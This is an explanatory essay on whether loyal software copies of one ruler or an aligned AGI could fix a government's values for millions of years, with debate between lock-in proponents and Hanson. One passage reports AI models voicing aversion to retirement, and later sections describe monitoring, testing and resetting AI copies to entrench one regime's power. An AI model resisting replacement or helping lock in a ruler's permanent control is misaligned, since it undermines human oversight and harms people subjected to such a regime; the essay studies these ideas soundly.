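# Value lock-in through loyal copies of a single principal

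## What it means for copies to fix one set of values

Value lock-in is a point after which the values of those in power are very unlikely to change for a very long time. It has no clear historical precedent. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and the officials who carry out policy have their own aims. Some writers on the long-term future think that minds running as software could remove these causes of change. A single person or group, the principal, could staff a government with copies of one loyal mind, store the original, and replace any copy whose values began to shift. Others expect values to change anyway, and some think a degree of permanence would be good.

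### Minds as files

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be a newly designed AI or a brain emulation, which is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People FAQ*, imagines better and better editions of a video game featuring the American football player Jerry Rice, until the simulated Rice gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would. At that point, the game contains a digital person, who could act in the physical world through a robot body or do an office job by email and video call.

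A saved state is a complete record of a digital mind at one moment. A computer can start one copy or a million from it, and all of them begin with the same memories, opinions and habits. Karnofsky expects a copy to think just like its original at first and then diverge from it as their experiences differ.

A digital mind need not age, and a spare saved state in another building protects it from fire. Its operator can also reset it by replacing the running copy with a fresh one from the saved state, erasing whatever the old copy had learned, including new opinions. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, also by Karnofsky (2021), describes a reset that covers a whole society. A head of government who controls the citizens' virtual environment reprograms it so that certain facts, such as who holds power, can never change. If one of these facts is about to change, the environment blocks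 the action or returns to an earlier state.

Resets address value drift, a change in a mind's or institution's values that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Error correction stores or computes data with redundancy so that a machine can detect and restore damaged parts. It guards against faulty hardware but not against value drift, because a mind can drift while its file remains undamaged.

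A ruler could start a million copies from one saved state, which might be an emulation of the ruler or of a trusted aide, or an AI trained to serve. The copies would staff the entire administration. They would assess taxes, hear court cases, inspect building sites, command the police and audit one another, so the ruler would not need the consent of any human official.

An exact copy of an ambitious ruler is a second ambitious ruler, so an emulation of the ruler, which looks like the safest choice, could become a rival. Goals such as "that I survive" or "that I govern" are indexical, meaning they refer to their holder, so two identical copies with the same indexical goal want different things. The ruler needs copies that put some shared aim above themselves. In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared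 aim.

### The distance to a working brain emulation

Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts that at roughly 0.00007 per cent of the whole brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of the 16,000 or so cells they identified in it. An image of an entire human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. Mapping the brain's structure is also easier than recording its activity. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously and individually, even in a worm with about 300 neurons, so modellers who know how cells connect still have to guess much of what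 the cells do.

Work on fruit flies shows the gap between mapping a brain and copying it. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026). Within days people were posting videos of "the fly" playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reviewed the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest published simulation gives every neuron the same settings, and the maker of one game-playing fly admitted overtraining it on a single music track. Flies are also an easier case than mammals, because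 wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A person's values are presumably among the things learned.

The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, says a human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". It could come sooner. Karnofsky sees no good way to forecast when neuroscience alone would achieve this, and thinks digital people could arrive within decades mainly because advanced AI might speed up the research.

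Some philosophers doubt that more of the same work would ever be enough. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that a wiring map omits serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons fire. These chemicals directly affect mood and motivation, which is why psychiatric drugs can change both without changing the wiring. If an emulation needs detail below the level of the neuron, there is more information to copy, in the worst case about every molecule. Mandelbaum also raises the possibility, still a live theory, that consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains. If that theory is right, and if wanting something involves feeling something, an emulation might want nothing and so have no values to fix.

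The point about chemistry makes emulation look harder rather than impossible, since Zanichelli and colleagues already count interacting chemical signalling systems among the minimum requirements. The point about feeling is harder to settle, and Mandelbaum does not claim to know that the biological theory is true. But a ruler's administration needs clerks who act on certain values, whether or not they feel anything. Karnofsky, who thinks that accurate emulations would be conscious, argues that unconscious ones could still work, spread and set up lasting communities to preserve the values they care about. The remaining question is whether a machine can reproduce the behaviour, and emulation is not the only candidate for doing so.

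That competitor is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that newly designed AGI minds could carry a principal's values even if emulation never works. Such a mind could spend a long time learning what the principal means by a concept, talk through edge cases, and keep a large record of the principal to help predict their later judgements.

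### Loyal to what?

Loyal copies could serve the principal's current orders, the values the principal held at the moment of copying, or the values the principal would reach after reflection, with better information and plenty of time to think. On the day the ruler starts the million copies, the choice hardly seems to matter, because the ruler's orders are new and express the ruler's values, and nobody yet knows what reflection would change.

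Whether copies serve the ruler's present orders, saved values or reflected values matters a great deal once the ruler's views change. Suppose the ruler took power believing that one religion should govern public life, but thirty years later no longer believes this and orders the courts to stop enforcing religious law. Copies that serve present orders comply immediately. Copies that serve the saved values refuse, because they see the ruler's change of mind as the kind of drift they exist to prevent. Copies that serve reflected values have to find out why the ruler's view changed. The new view is some evidence of where reflection leads if the ruler reached it by reading, arguing and thinking, but not if it came from dementia, flattery or coercion. The ruler can't settle the matter with another order, because the copies are trying to judge whether the ruler's orders should still count.

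The options also differ in what happens when the ruler dies. An administration that runs on orders needs a successor to give them. The ruler could avoid this by becoming a digital mind and staying in office, but that mind would go on learning, and every change in it would affect how obedient copies govern the country. Saved values do not have this weakness, since nobody has to stay alive to hold them.

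Copies of a ruler will keep facing questions the ruler never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a stored mind copes with this far better than a text does. Nobody today can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology, because they wrote down too little of what they thought. An institution that had saved the ruler's mind could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask. This only works if it saved the mind itself rather than an imitation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model imitates the writer's style and stated views, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer would either find the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, an imitation of the ruler would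 answer each new question with a plausible ruling in the ruler's style, but it might not be what the ruler would have decided.

Even a true copy has to think before it can answer, which makes saved values hard to separate from reflected ones. To rule on a question from year thirty, a fresh copy must learn about thirty years of events, weigh considerations it has never met, and perhaps notice that two of its convictions conflict. At some point this becomes reflection. A ruler who wants only the saved values has to specify how much thinking the copies may do, and may have had no opinion on that when the values were saved.

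Karnofsky suggests that digital people could have copies of themselves study a philosophical question in depth and report back, so the ruler would not have to guess what reflection would lead to. The copies might return with different answers, and someone would then have to choose how to combine them. They might also all agree. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that institutions willing to do philosophy could converge on much the same conduct from very different starting points, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. In that case it would matter little whose mind the administration had copied, provided that the copies served the values reached through reflection.

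### When values count as locked in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. For values, this means that many different values might at first end up with the powerful, but later all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count lock-in that lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is, even if it is not permanent. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, without being able to foresee such things as the weather or the exact DNA of future people.

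In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry similarly defines it as the point when nobody can alter the values any longer. Both definitions are about ability, which makes them hard to apply to the ruler's administration, where a million copies hold every office in the country. The copies could repeal the founding law tomorrow, and the only obstacle is that they do not want to. Whether change is "almost impossible" then depends on whose abilities count, and that is hard to decide when those able to make the change have been built to dislike it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition for this reason. Their definition suits loyal copies better, because the ruler's scheme works entirely through what the copies want.

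An acknowledged drawback of the predictive definition is that it puts a rash decree in the same class as a society that has deliberated for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to encounter a new one. Anyone who objects to lock-in because it prevents correction will also want to consider Ord's question about ability.

The earlier *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) used a narrower idea, in which the values belong to a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If an AGI singleton exists and its values are stable, those values are locked in. This is better read as one route to lock-in than as a definition of it. Two rival blocs, each run by copies with fixed values and neither able to defeat the other, would not be a singleton, but an observer might still be able to predict the values of the powerful for a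 very long time. The ruler of a single country could have a million perfectly loyal copies and still not lock in any values, because a stronger neighbour might invade. Removing that threat takes a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power.

Under the predictive definition, what gets locked in also depends on the kind of loyalty. Copies that serve present orders lock in who rules, but the ruler, and no one else, can still change the values. Copies that serve the saved values produce value lock-in in the full sense. If copies serve reflected values and the imagined observer could foresee where the reflection would lead, the values would be locked in from the first day, even though nobody in the administration would yet know what they were.

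### What present AI shares with the picture

Current AI can already be copied. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set by training, which are stored in an ordinary file. Many sessions start from identical weights, and one developer can direct thousands of them toward one goal. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents, a hundredth of the ruler's staff, for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

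A new session carries nothing over from earlier sessions unless the operator supplies it, as operators now often do. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* page, which tracks what AI companies offer, listed "Memory across conversations" even for the free version of Anthropic's Claude. Such features commonly save notes and feed them back to the model as text, leaving its weights unchanged. Two sessions with different notes can behave differently, and researchers have begun to test whether a long run of text shifts a model's goals, but deleting the notes restores the starting point. Learning that changes the weights requires further training, which produces a new version of the model.

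Present AI is not dependably loyal to anyone. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote, people knew less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control other people, and the methods are still imperfect. Copies with identical weights all start with the same dispositions, good or bad, but these need not match the principal's.

Developers also replace their models, often within a couple of years. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail. In its November 2025 commitments on model deprecation and preservation, however, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits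 To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed this as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company made an exception and kept the model available, but The Decoder noted that it made no such commitment for later models, because the cost of running old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

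Some people object to retirement on the models' behalf. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many models, especially older Claude models, express strong aversion to being retired, and that newer ones express less. What a model writes about itself is weak evidence of what it wants. But in the passage Starlight quotes, Claude Opus 4 writes about the end of "this particular way of being Claude", which every session of that model shares. A wish to avoid that end would give a million copies a shared interest in their own preservation, separate from the principal's interests.

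## The case that loyal copies could make values permanent

Copies that wanted to survive would resist replacement, which would be a problem for a ruler who relies on resets. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) supposes that a superorganism's members would accept replacement, and works out what a government could do with such a workforce.

### Short shifts from one saved state

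Shulman starts with productivity. People work worse when they are tired, bored or distracted. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when the worker was at their best, and start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up. Once the copy had finished, the employer would delete it and give its computing power to a fresh one. If a task needed background knowledge, one copy would learn it, and the employer would start later copies from that copy's saved state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

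The same routine can control loyalty. Testing one fresh copy shows what all of them would do at first. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. The ruler's security service might offer one copy a bribe, tell another that the ruler has died, and convince a third that a coup has already succeeded. A human official who has taken one loyalty test will be on guard for the next, but each fresh copy starts with no memory of earlier tests, so testers can keep trying new ones without alerting later copies.

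An enemy who stole the saved state could run copies of it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that attackers could use exact copies to search for psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, then use that attack on every related copy.

The values of a copy that passes every test may still change as it works, so Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a short period. A tax inspector, for example, could work for a week and then be deleted, and another copy of the same mind would take over its cases. One saved state could supply billions of copies "to staff an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", possibly one for every other resident of the country. Shulman leaves open whether they would enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, a liberal democratic constitution, or a totalitarian regime that never ends.

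Short shifts suit a guard or a tax inspector better than a general planning a campaign, who needs to remember what happened last month. The country also changes after the original is saved, and bringing a fresh copy up to date might change its values. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed attempt to deal with this problem.

### Three premises

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They need three premises:

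1. People could store detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build institutions that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them, or until the values themselves call for a stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

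All three concern what people with AGI could do if they wanted to. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to try.

The values could vary widely. An institution might ensure that citizens always make major decisions democratically, that nobody builds certain weapons, that everyone reveres a particular religion, or that the wishes of some group always prevail. Error correction makes gradual corruption of the stored record extremely unlikely. Accidents that destroy a whole record at once, such as earthquakes, are usually rare and easy to notice, so an institution with records on every continent can replace the lost one long before the next accident. It can protect its AI systems and the equipment it would need to rebuild in the same way. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act would destroy everything.

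A perfect record of the ruler's values has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which requires both making loyal minds and keeping them loyal as they learn.

### An easier form of alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The paper concedes that nobody has solved it and that it could be very hard. But an AI might eventually serve more reliably than a human official, who nearly always wants other things too, such as survival, status or sex. Designers who understood how an AI acquires its goals might give it a single aim, test it in simulated emergencies, and perhaps read its thoughts. They would also be improving on a system that already works fairly well, since many human regimes last a long time even though the people who staff them share few of the regime's goals.

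Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then argue that lock-in needs only a relatively simple version of alignment. Much of the worry about alignment concerns AI far more capable than people, whose plans its makers could not follow. Running the ruler's courts and tax offices doesn't require AI that capable. Human officials already run a country as large as China, so a million minds of roughly human ability should be able to run the ruler's country.

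The loyal minds also would not have to outperform disloyal ones. Unlike a company racing its competitors, a dominant institution can spend ten years studying a model before using it, because it can forbid everyone else to use a faster and less careful rival. It could use alignment methods that would be far too inefficient in a market, such as working through a mind's reasoning in fine detail with the best tools available.

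The copies' values also don't have to be exactly right. If the aim is to stop anyone using weapons of mass destruction, the copies can judge some borderline cases differently from their makers as long as they stop every flagrant one. The ruler might accept copies that share most of the ruler's values because the alternative is a line of human heirs. Some of those values would be lost each time power passed to a new heir, but power would pass to the copies only once.

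These concessions help an institution that already dominates, but the ruler still has to compete to reach that position. If AGI spreads before anyone solves alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept this, but they expect such a failure to leave misaligned AI in charge rather than bring back ordinary politics. Human-level copies may also be unable to understand what a more capable AI is doing, so the ruler's institution would have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban any AI more capable than its staff.

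The paper favours newly designed minds over emulations for this work. An emulation would preserve a person's goals in great detail, but it would also keep the person's indexical goals and the human tendency to drift. Modifying the emulation or imposing strong institutional control might help. The paper also expects new kinds of AGI to arrive first. Bostrom and Shulman add that if an AI has no indexical goals, its makers can copy it to get a population with the same motives, and that the population's behaviour would provide a lot of data for predicting what any member will do.

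### Two wives and one husband

Even a loyal mind's values can drift, because helping to run a country means learning new facts and adjusting habits of thought. If designers could keep an AI's goals in a separate part of the software that learning never changed, they could prevent this drift by storing that part safely. But human values seem to be spread over many intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AGI's values may be too. Goals also depend on concepts. A mind that protects marriage needs some idea of what a marriage is, and if that idea changes, it is hard to know what happens to the goal.

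In earlier notes, Riedel assumed a stable AGI. The later paper describes procedures an institution could use to keep its values steady even if some of its minds drift. These procedures are easiest to understand through a single example.

Suppose the ruler's religion allows one spouse at a time and forbids divorce. Sixty years after the ruler took power, a married citizen who has become a digital mind copies herself. Both women remember the wedding and love the husband, and each asks the court to recognise her as his wife, a question the ruler, now dead, never considered.

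An institution staffed by loyal copies of a ruler could expect every copy, down to the court clerks, to hold the ruler's full values and apply them. Or it could have one central source interpret the values while the copies aim to do whatever that source would want. For complex values, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively favour the central source. The institution can then put great effort into getting one interpretation right, and a clerk who is unsure will ask. If every office interpreted the values for itself, the courts and the army might slowly develop different aims and end up in conflict. The weakness of a central source is that everything depends on it. They would address this by having several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before issuing any ruling.

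So the clerk sends the case up, and the administration starts a fresh copy of the ruler's saved mind to act as judge. A copy of an ambitious ruler is still ambitious, but this one runs for only a few days and commands nobody, so it can do little to gain power. It has experienced nothing since the day the ruler saved it, so its values have had no chance to drift. The administration has to tell it that people can now copy themselves, how the process works, and what this couple promised each other, but leaves out anything it doesn't need, since any new information might change its values.

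Even a short briefing can sway a verdict. A judge who hears the original wife first may think of the copy as an intruder, while one who hears the copy first may see two people with equal claims. The administration therefore starts, say, twelve judges and gives each a summary that presents the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some of the judges advise on how to brief the others, and then they all discuss the case. If they agree, the order probably didn't matter. If their verdicts still depend on what they heard first, and they think it shouldn't matter, then either some of them have drifted or the ruler's values don't settle the case.

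Twelve judges could also drift together. Suppose they read widely about personal identity and conclude that a vow binds only the person who made it, that neither woman is still quite that person, and that the marriage is over. The administration then starts another copy of the ruler that has not done this reading and tells it, briefly and accurately, that the judges are about to end a marriage although nobody has died. If this copy is confident that the judges have broken a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the institution treats their verdict as drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would also have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less informed copy object, and would let such copies question the judges at length about their reasoning.

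The less exposed copy might, however, object only because the judges have learned something it doesn't know. The paper acknowledges that the line between drifting and responding properly to new facts depends on the original goal. A ruler who wanted the saved values enforced would side with the less exposed copy, while one who wanted the values that reflection would reach might side with the judges and would need another way to catch bad arguments. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar check to protect digital minds from manipulation, in which an earlier saved state of the mind would watch the effects of a proposed change and then approve or veto it.

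To apply the judges' ruling, the administration looks for the smallest change to the clerks' saved state that will teach them the new rule, tests the altered version thoroughly, and from then on resets clerks to it. Frequent resets leave each clerk less time to stray. They also make testing easier, because testers only have to predict how a clerk will respond to a day's events rather than ten years of them.

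Some jobs take longer than a short shift. A copy that investigates a ring of fraudsters for two years has to keep its memories, and the experience might well change it. Copies with less exposure to the case supervise the investigator and keep testing its loyalty. They can't always tell whether a particular decision is right, but they can step in before the investigator does something catastrophic.

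The institution can also give the same question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority, which protects against drift that is effectively random. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of having gone wrong, the chance that at least three had done so would be about 1 in 100,000. But copies of one mind are not fully independent. An argument that misleads one of them may well mislead all five, so that they all vote for the wrong answer. The main protection is then the copies that never heard the argument.

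A few questions might keep causing trouble whatever the institution did. For example, every judge who thinks hard about the two wives might begin to wonder what a soul is and end up doubting the religion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that in most such cases the institution could find the cause and modify the minds to behave as intended. If it couldn't, it could stop considering the question. The court could pick an imperfect answer that does no great harm by the ruler's standards, perhaps that the first wife stays married and the second is single. The government could stop married people from copying themselves, and weak AI systems could learn to recognise the argument about souls so that no copy of the ruler has to encounter it again.

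At the extreme, the institution could halt all inquiry that might unsettle its values, and stop everyone else's inquiry too if it had the power. Even incoherent values could last under this policy, because nobody would inquire far enough to discover the incoherence.

According to the paper, purely technological progress is unlikely to cause much drift. The example of the two wives casts a little doubt on this, because the ruler's courts would not have had to think about the souls of copies if copying had never been invented. An institution that wanted to avoid unforeseen dilemmas entirely could also freeze technology. It would then have little left to learn, and so little reason to drift. But if it froze technology too soon, it might never be able to leave Earth.

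Most of these procedures work equally well against changes the ruler would have welcomed. The authors acknowledge this and hope that few institutions would choose to give up philosophy. They describe the extreme options partly because an unscrupulous ruler might use them.

### Outlasting disasters and rivals

The third premise concerns threats from outside. A dominant institution could make far more loyal minds than its opponents could, and use some of them to watch for anyone building a rival. Natural disasters are a separate problem, and even rare ones matter over millions of years.

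Ord's *The Precipice* put the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. The case for a longer span therefore relies on AI being harder to destroy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight for years and starves plants and then animals. An administration of digital minds could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Pandemics would not affect it. Much larger asteroids could melt the planet's surface, but they are far rarer than the one that killed the dinosaurs, and future technology could probably deflect them.

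Changes in the Sun will end complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, so an institution that lasted longer would have to move. It might settle a few nearby solar systems, close enough to exchange messages with a delay of some years. If it spread further, each expedition would carry the same stored values and agreed procedures for settling differences if two branches met again. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see three limits that preparation could not remove: an alien civilisation that is already stronger at first contact, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the entire universe.

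### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the premises about storage and defence solid. They are less certain about the second premise, that an institution could go on faithfully pursuing its values, because they have doubts about both making AI loyal and keeping it loyal. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they say they have no arguments that identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

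They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, though they give no figure. Such a civilisation could stagnate completely. If it is willing to give up economic growth and new technology, they think it could quite easily avoid changes in values.

They think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens. More cautiously, they say the arguments point fairly robustly to a probability of at least 20 per cent. Part of their doubt comes from physics, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years.

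Being confident that an institution could stagnate for a million years gives us little reason to think it could also grow, invent and explore without drifting. A ruler who wanted a rich and inventive country with unchanging values would depend much more on the judges, supervisors and resets, which are the least certain part of the argument. The paper does allow that these mechanisms might be unnecessary, because values might settle by default once no major technology was left to invent, people no longer died of old age, anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage.

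### From ten years to forever

Many past emperors and dictators would have liked to keep things as they were. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asks why they failed. His reasons include the deaths of rulers, the turnover of generations, limits on what a government can see and control, and natural events such as changes in climate. Many governments have also wanted improvement more than permanence. Karnofsky thinks digital people could weaken all these causes of change, partly because the powerful could copy themselves to monitor everyone else. He is least sure that technology would remove competition between societies, because governments of digital people could still attack one another.

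Karnofsky also argues that a society that keeps its options open can still choose lock-in later, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the same point by assuming a fixed yearly chance of entering some stable state. If that chance were one in a thousand, a society would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding every such state for 10,000 years.

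An open society could lower the yearly chance by taking precautions. But if those precautions made every such state very unlikely forever, at least one feature of the society would be permanent. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his reasoning about lock-in and considers the topic one of the less developed parts of his series.

The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a review titled *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the core of the argument. It combines the potential immortality of software minds with the very rapid technological progress that AGI might bring. Hanson takes the argument to mean that some organisation would probably use AGI to take over the world and then make its values permanent.

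MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. This is not the strongest version of the case, because the copies might be rivals.

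MacAskill's other example avoids that problem. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The power gives the AGI authority over the army and the police, or builds their AI systems and robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. The power also stores the AGI's weights in several places. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a United States in which people could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the Constitution meant, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

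The essay also covers the people outside the government. MacAskill thinks that, after AGI, most new minds will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences as well. Over time, the ruler could replace a population that needs watching with one designed to approve of the regime. Most accounts of a permanent dictatorship assume instead that the population secretly hates it.

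None of this has to be ready on the day the ruler takes power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to develop ways to last a few centuries. It could put off much of the work, and even the decision about which values to keep. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure its power for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on.

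Whether this makes the ruler's values permanent depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, or roughly ten million years, and no chance of surviving forever. If the risk halves with each period, its chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. The ruler's copies would therefore have to keep getting better at preventing drift and rebellion, even though each period is twice as long as the last.

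## The case that immortal copies would still change

Hanson accepts much of this picture but rejects its conclusion. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of brain emulations (ems), assumes that computers can copy these minds, archive them and run them at a thousand times human speed. He still expects their values to change. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality doesn't give a mind fixed values or power over others. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time.

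### Old firms, old people and old software

Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet Hanson observes that their values often change greatly. One reason is that a firm must hire to survive, and its recruits bring values that the founders did not choose. An administration of the ruler's copies hires nobody, so it escapes this kind of change. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2005), called succession the key to a totalitarian state's longevity, and feared any technology that would help solve the problem of succession.

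Competition can also change an organization's priorities, even when the same person stays in charge. For example, a family grocer might start opening on Sundays because the supermarket does. A saved state doesn't protect against that kind of pressure.

Hanson's second example is that people change their values within a single lifetime. This applies better to a copy that works for years, such as the one investigating the fraud ring, than to a clerk the administration resets every week.

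His third example is software, which can last forever but "consistently rots". A stored program stays the same, but it stops working when the machines and other programs around it change, and programmers then have to revise it. Google engineers explain in a guide on Abseil that the need for such revision depends on how long people need the code, which can range from minutes to decades. A program that is useful for only an hour will probably never have to adapt to a new operating system.

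A clerk that is reset after a short shift barely needs to adapt to a changing world, but the saved state it starts from has to last for decades. Sixty years after the ruler saved it, the file does not contain the current tax code. Somebody has to revise it, and any update could change its values. Resets therefore move the problem from a million clerks to the one file they all start from, which at least gives the ruler's testers less to examine.

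### Minds that wear out

Hanson thinks changing surroundings are only part of why systems rot. In a post about decay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he contrasts simple modular things with complex adaptive systems. An owner with enough money can keep a car running indefinitely by replacing its parts. A firm or a brain adapts by changing how its many parts relate to one another, which rarely produces a part that anyone could replace. As such systems adapt to one set of conditions, they become harder to adapt to another. Hanson sees this in human brains, which learn less easily with age, and in empires, legal systems and machine learning.

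The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that old software often becomes more flexible. Linux began as an operating system for one kind of personal computer, and after years of revision it runs much of the internet. Hanson replies in *Why Does Software Rot?* that such systems have kept their core architecture. He uses "architecture" for the part of a system that is hard to change without changing the rest, and "content" for the part that is easy to add or alter. A system can absorb new content for a long time if its architecture suits a stable problem. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers mostly have to start again.

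The ruler's saved mind can learn a new tax rate without changing the structure of its thinking. Discovering that one citizen can become two might change that structure, because the mind's ideas of property, marriage and punishment all assume that a person stays one person.

According to *The Age of Em*, emulated minds ("ems") would age in this way even though they need not die. After at most a few subjective centuries, as experienced by the em, it could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. Writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson put a long-lived em's useful career at perhaps one subjective century. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, that century would pass in about five weeks. A government run at that speed for a million years would need ten million successive careers of that length.

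A reset fully removes this rigidity, since the fresh copy is as flexible as the original was. But it does so by erasing the experience that made the old copy both rigid and good at the job. Hanson expects most working ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks. A ruler who saved an aide at 50 would get skilled copies that were already somewhat set in their ways. Copies of the same aide saved at 20 would learn more easily but might need thirty years of training. At a thousand times human speed, the training would take only eleven days, but the trainee would still live through thirty years in which their values could change.

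Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work in an em society. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the time the day is over. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Unlike in the ruler's scheme, the em who made the spur can keep learning. To keep values fixed, the ruler would have to stop that em from learning too, or closely supervise what it learned.

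Hanson expects fresh scans of young humans to replace the long-lived ems when they wear out. The new ems would have the values of their own generation, so the ruler would face the problem of succession again. The ruler could avoid this by going back to an archived copy of the original mind, but would then have to retrain it.

Copies can also become rigid without becoming disloyal. In Hanson's account, ems retire because younger ones work better, and an old judge who can't learn a new field may hold the ruler's values as firmly as ever. Mental ageing threatens the ruler's government only if the government has to compete with more flexible minds or solve a problem that its own minds can't handle.

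Hanson knows of one clear exception to rot, which is generalist species. Individual animals age, but some species have stayed adaptable for very long periods. He suspects that this has continually required large sacrifices, and he thinks people who imagine an eternal mind preserving its values have not taken rot seriously enough. The exception partly helps the ruler, because a young animal starts from a fertilised egg much as a clerk starts from a saved state. But natural selection keeps changing a species' genes, while the saved state is meant to stay the same.

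### What shared values cost

Hanson had raised another objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 reply to Shulman's paper on superorganisms. Shulman argued that groups with shared values could coordinate in ways that others could not. He imagined a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. Self-interested people would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism would consider it no worse than the deletions and replacements it carries out every day.

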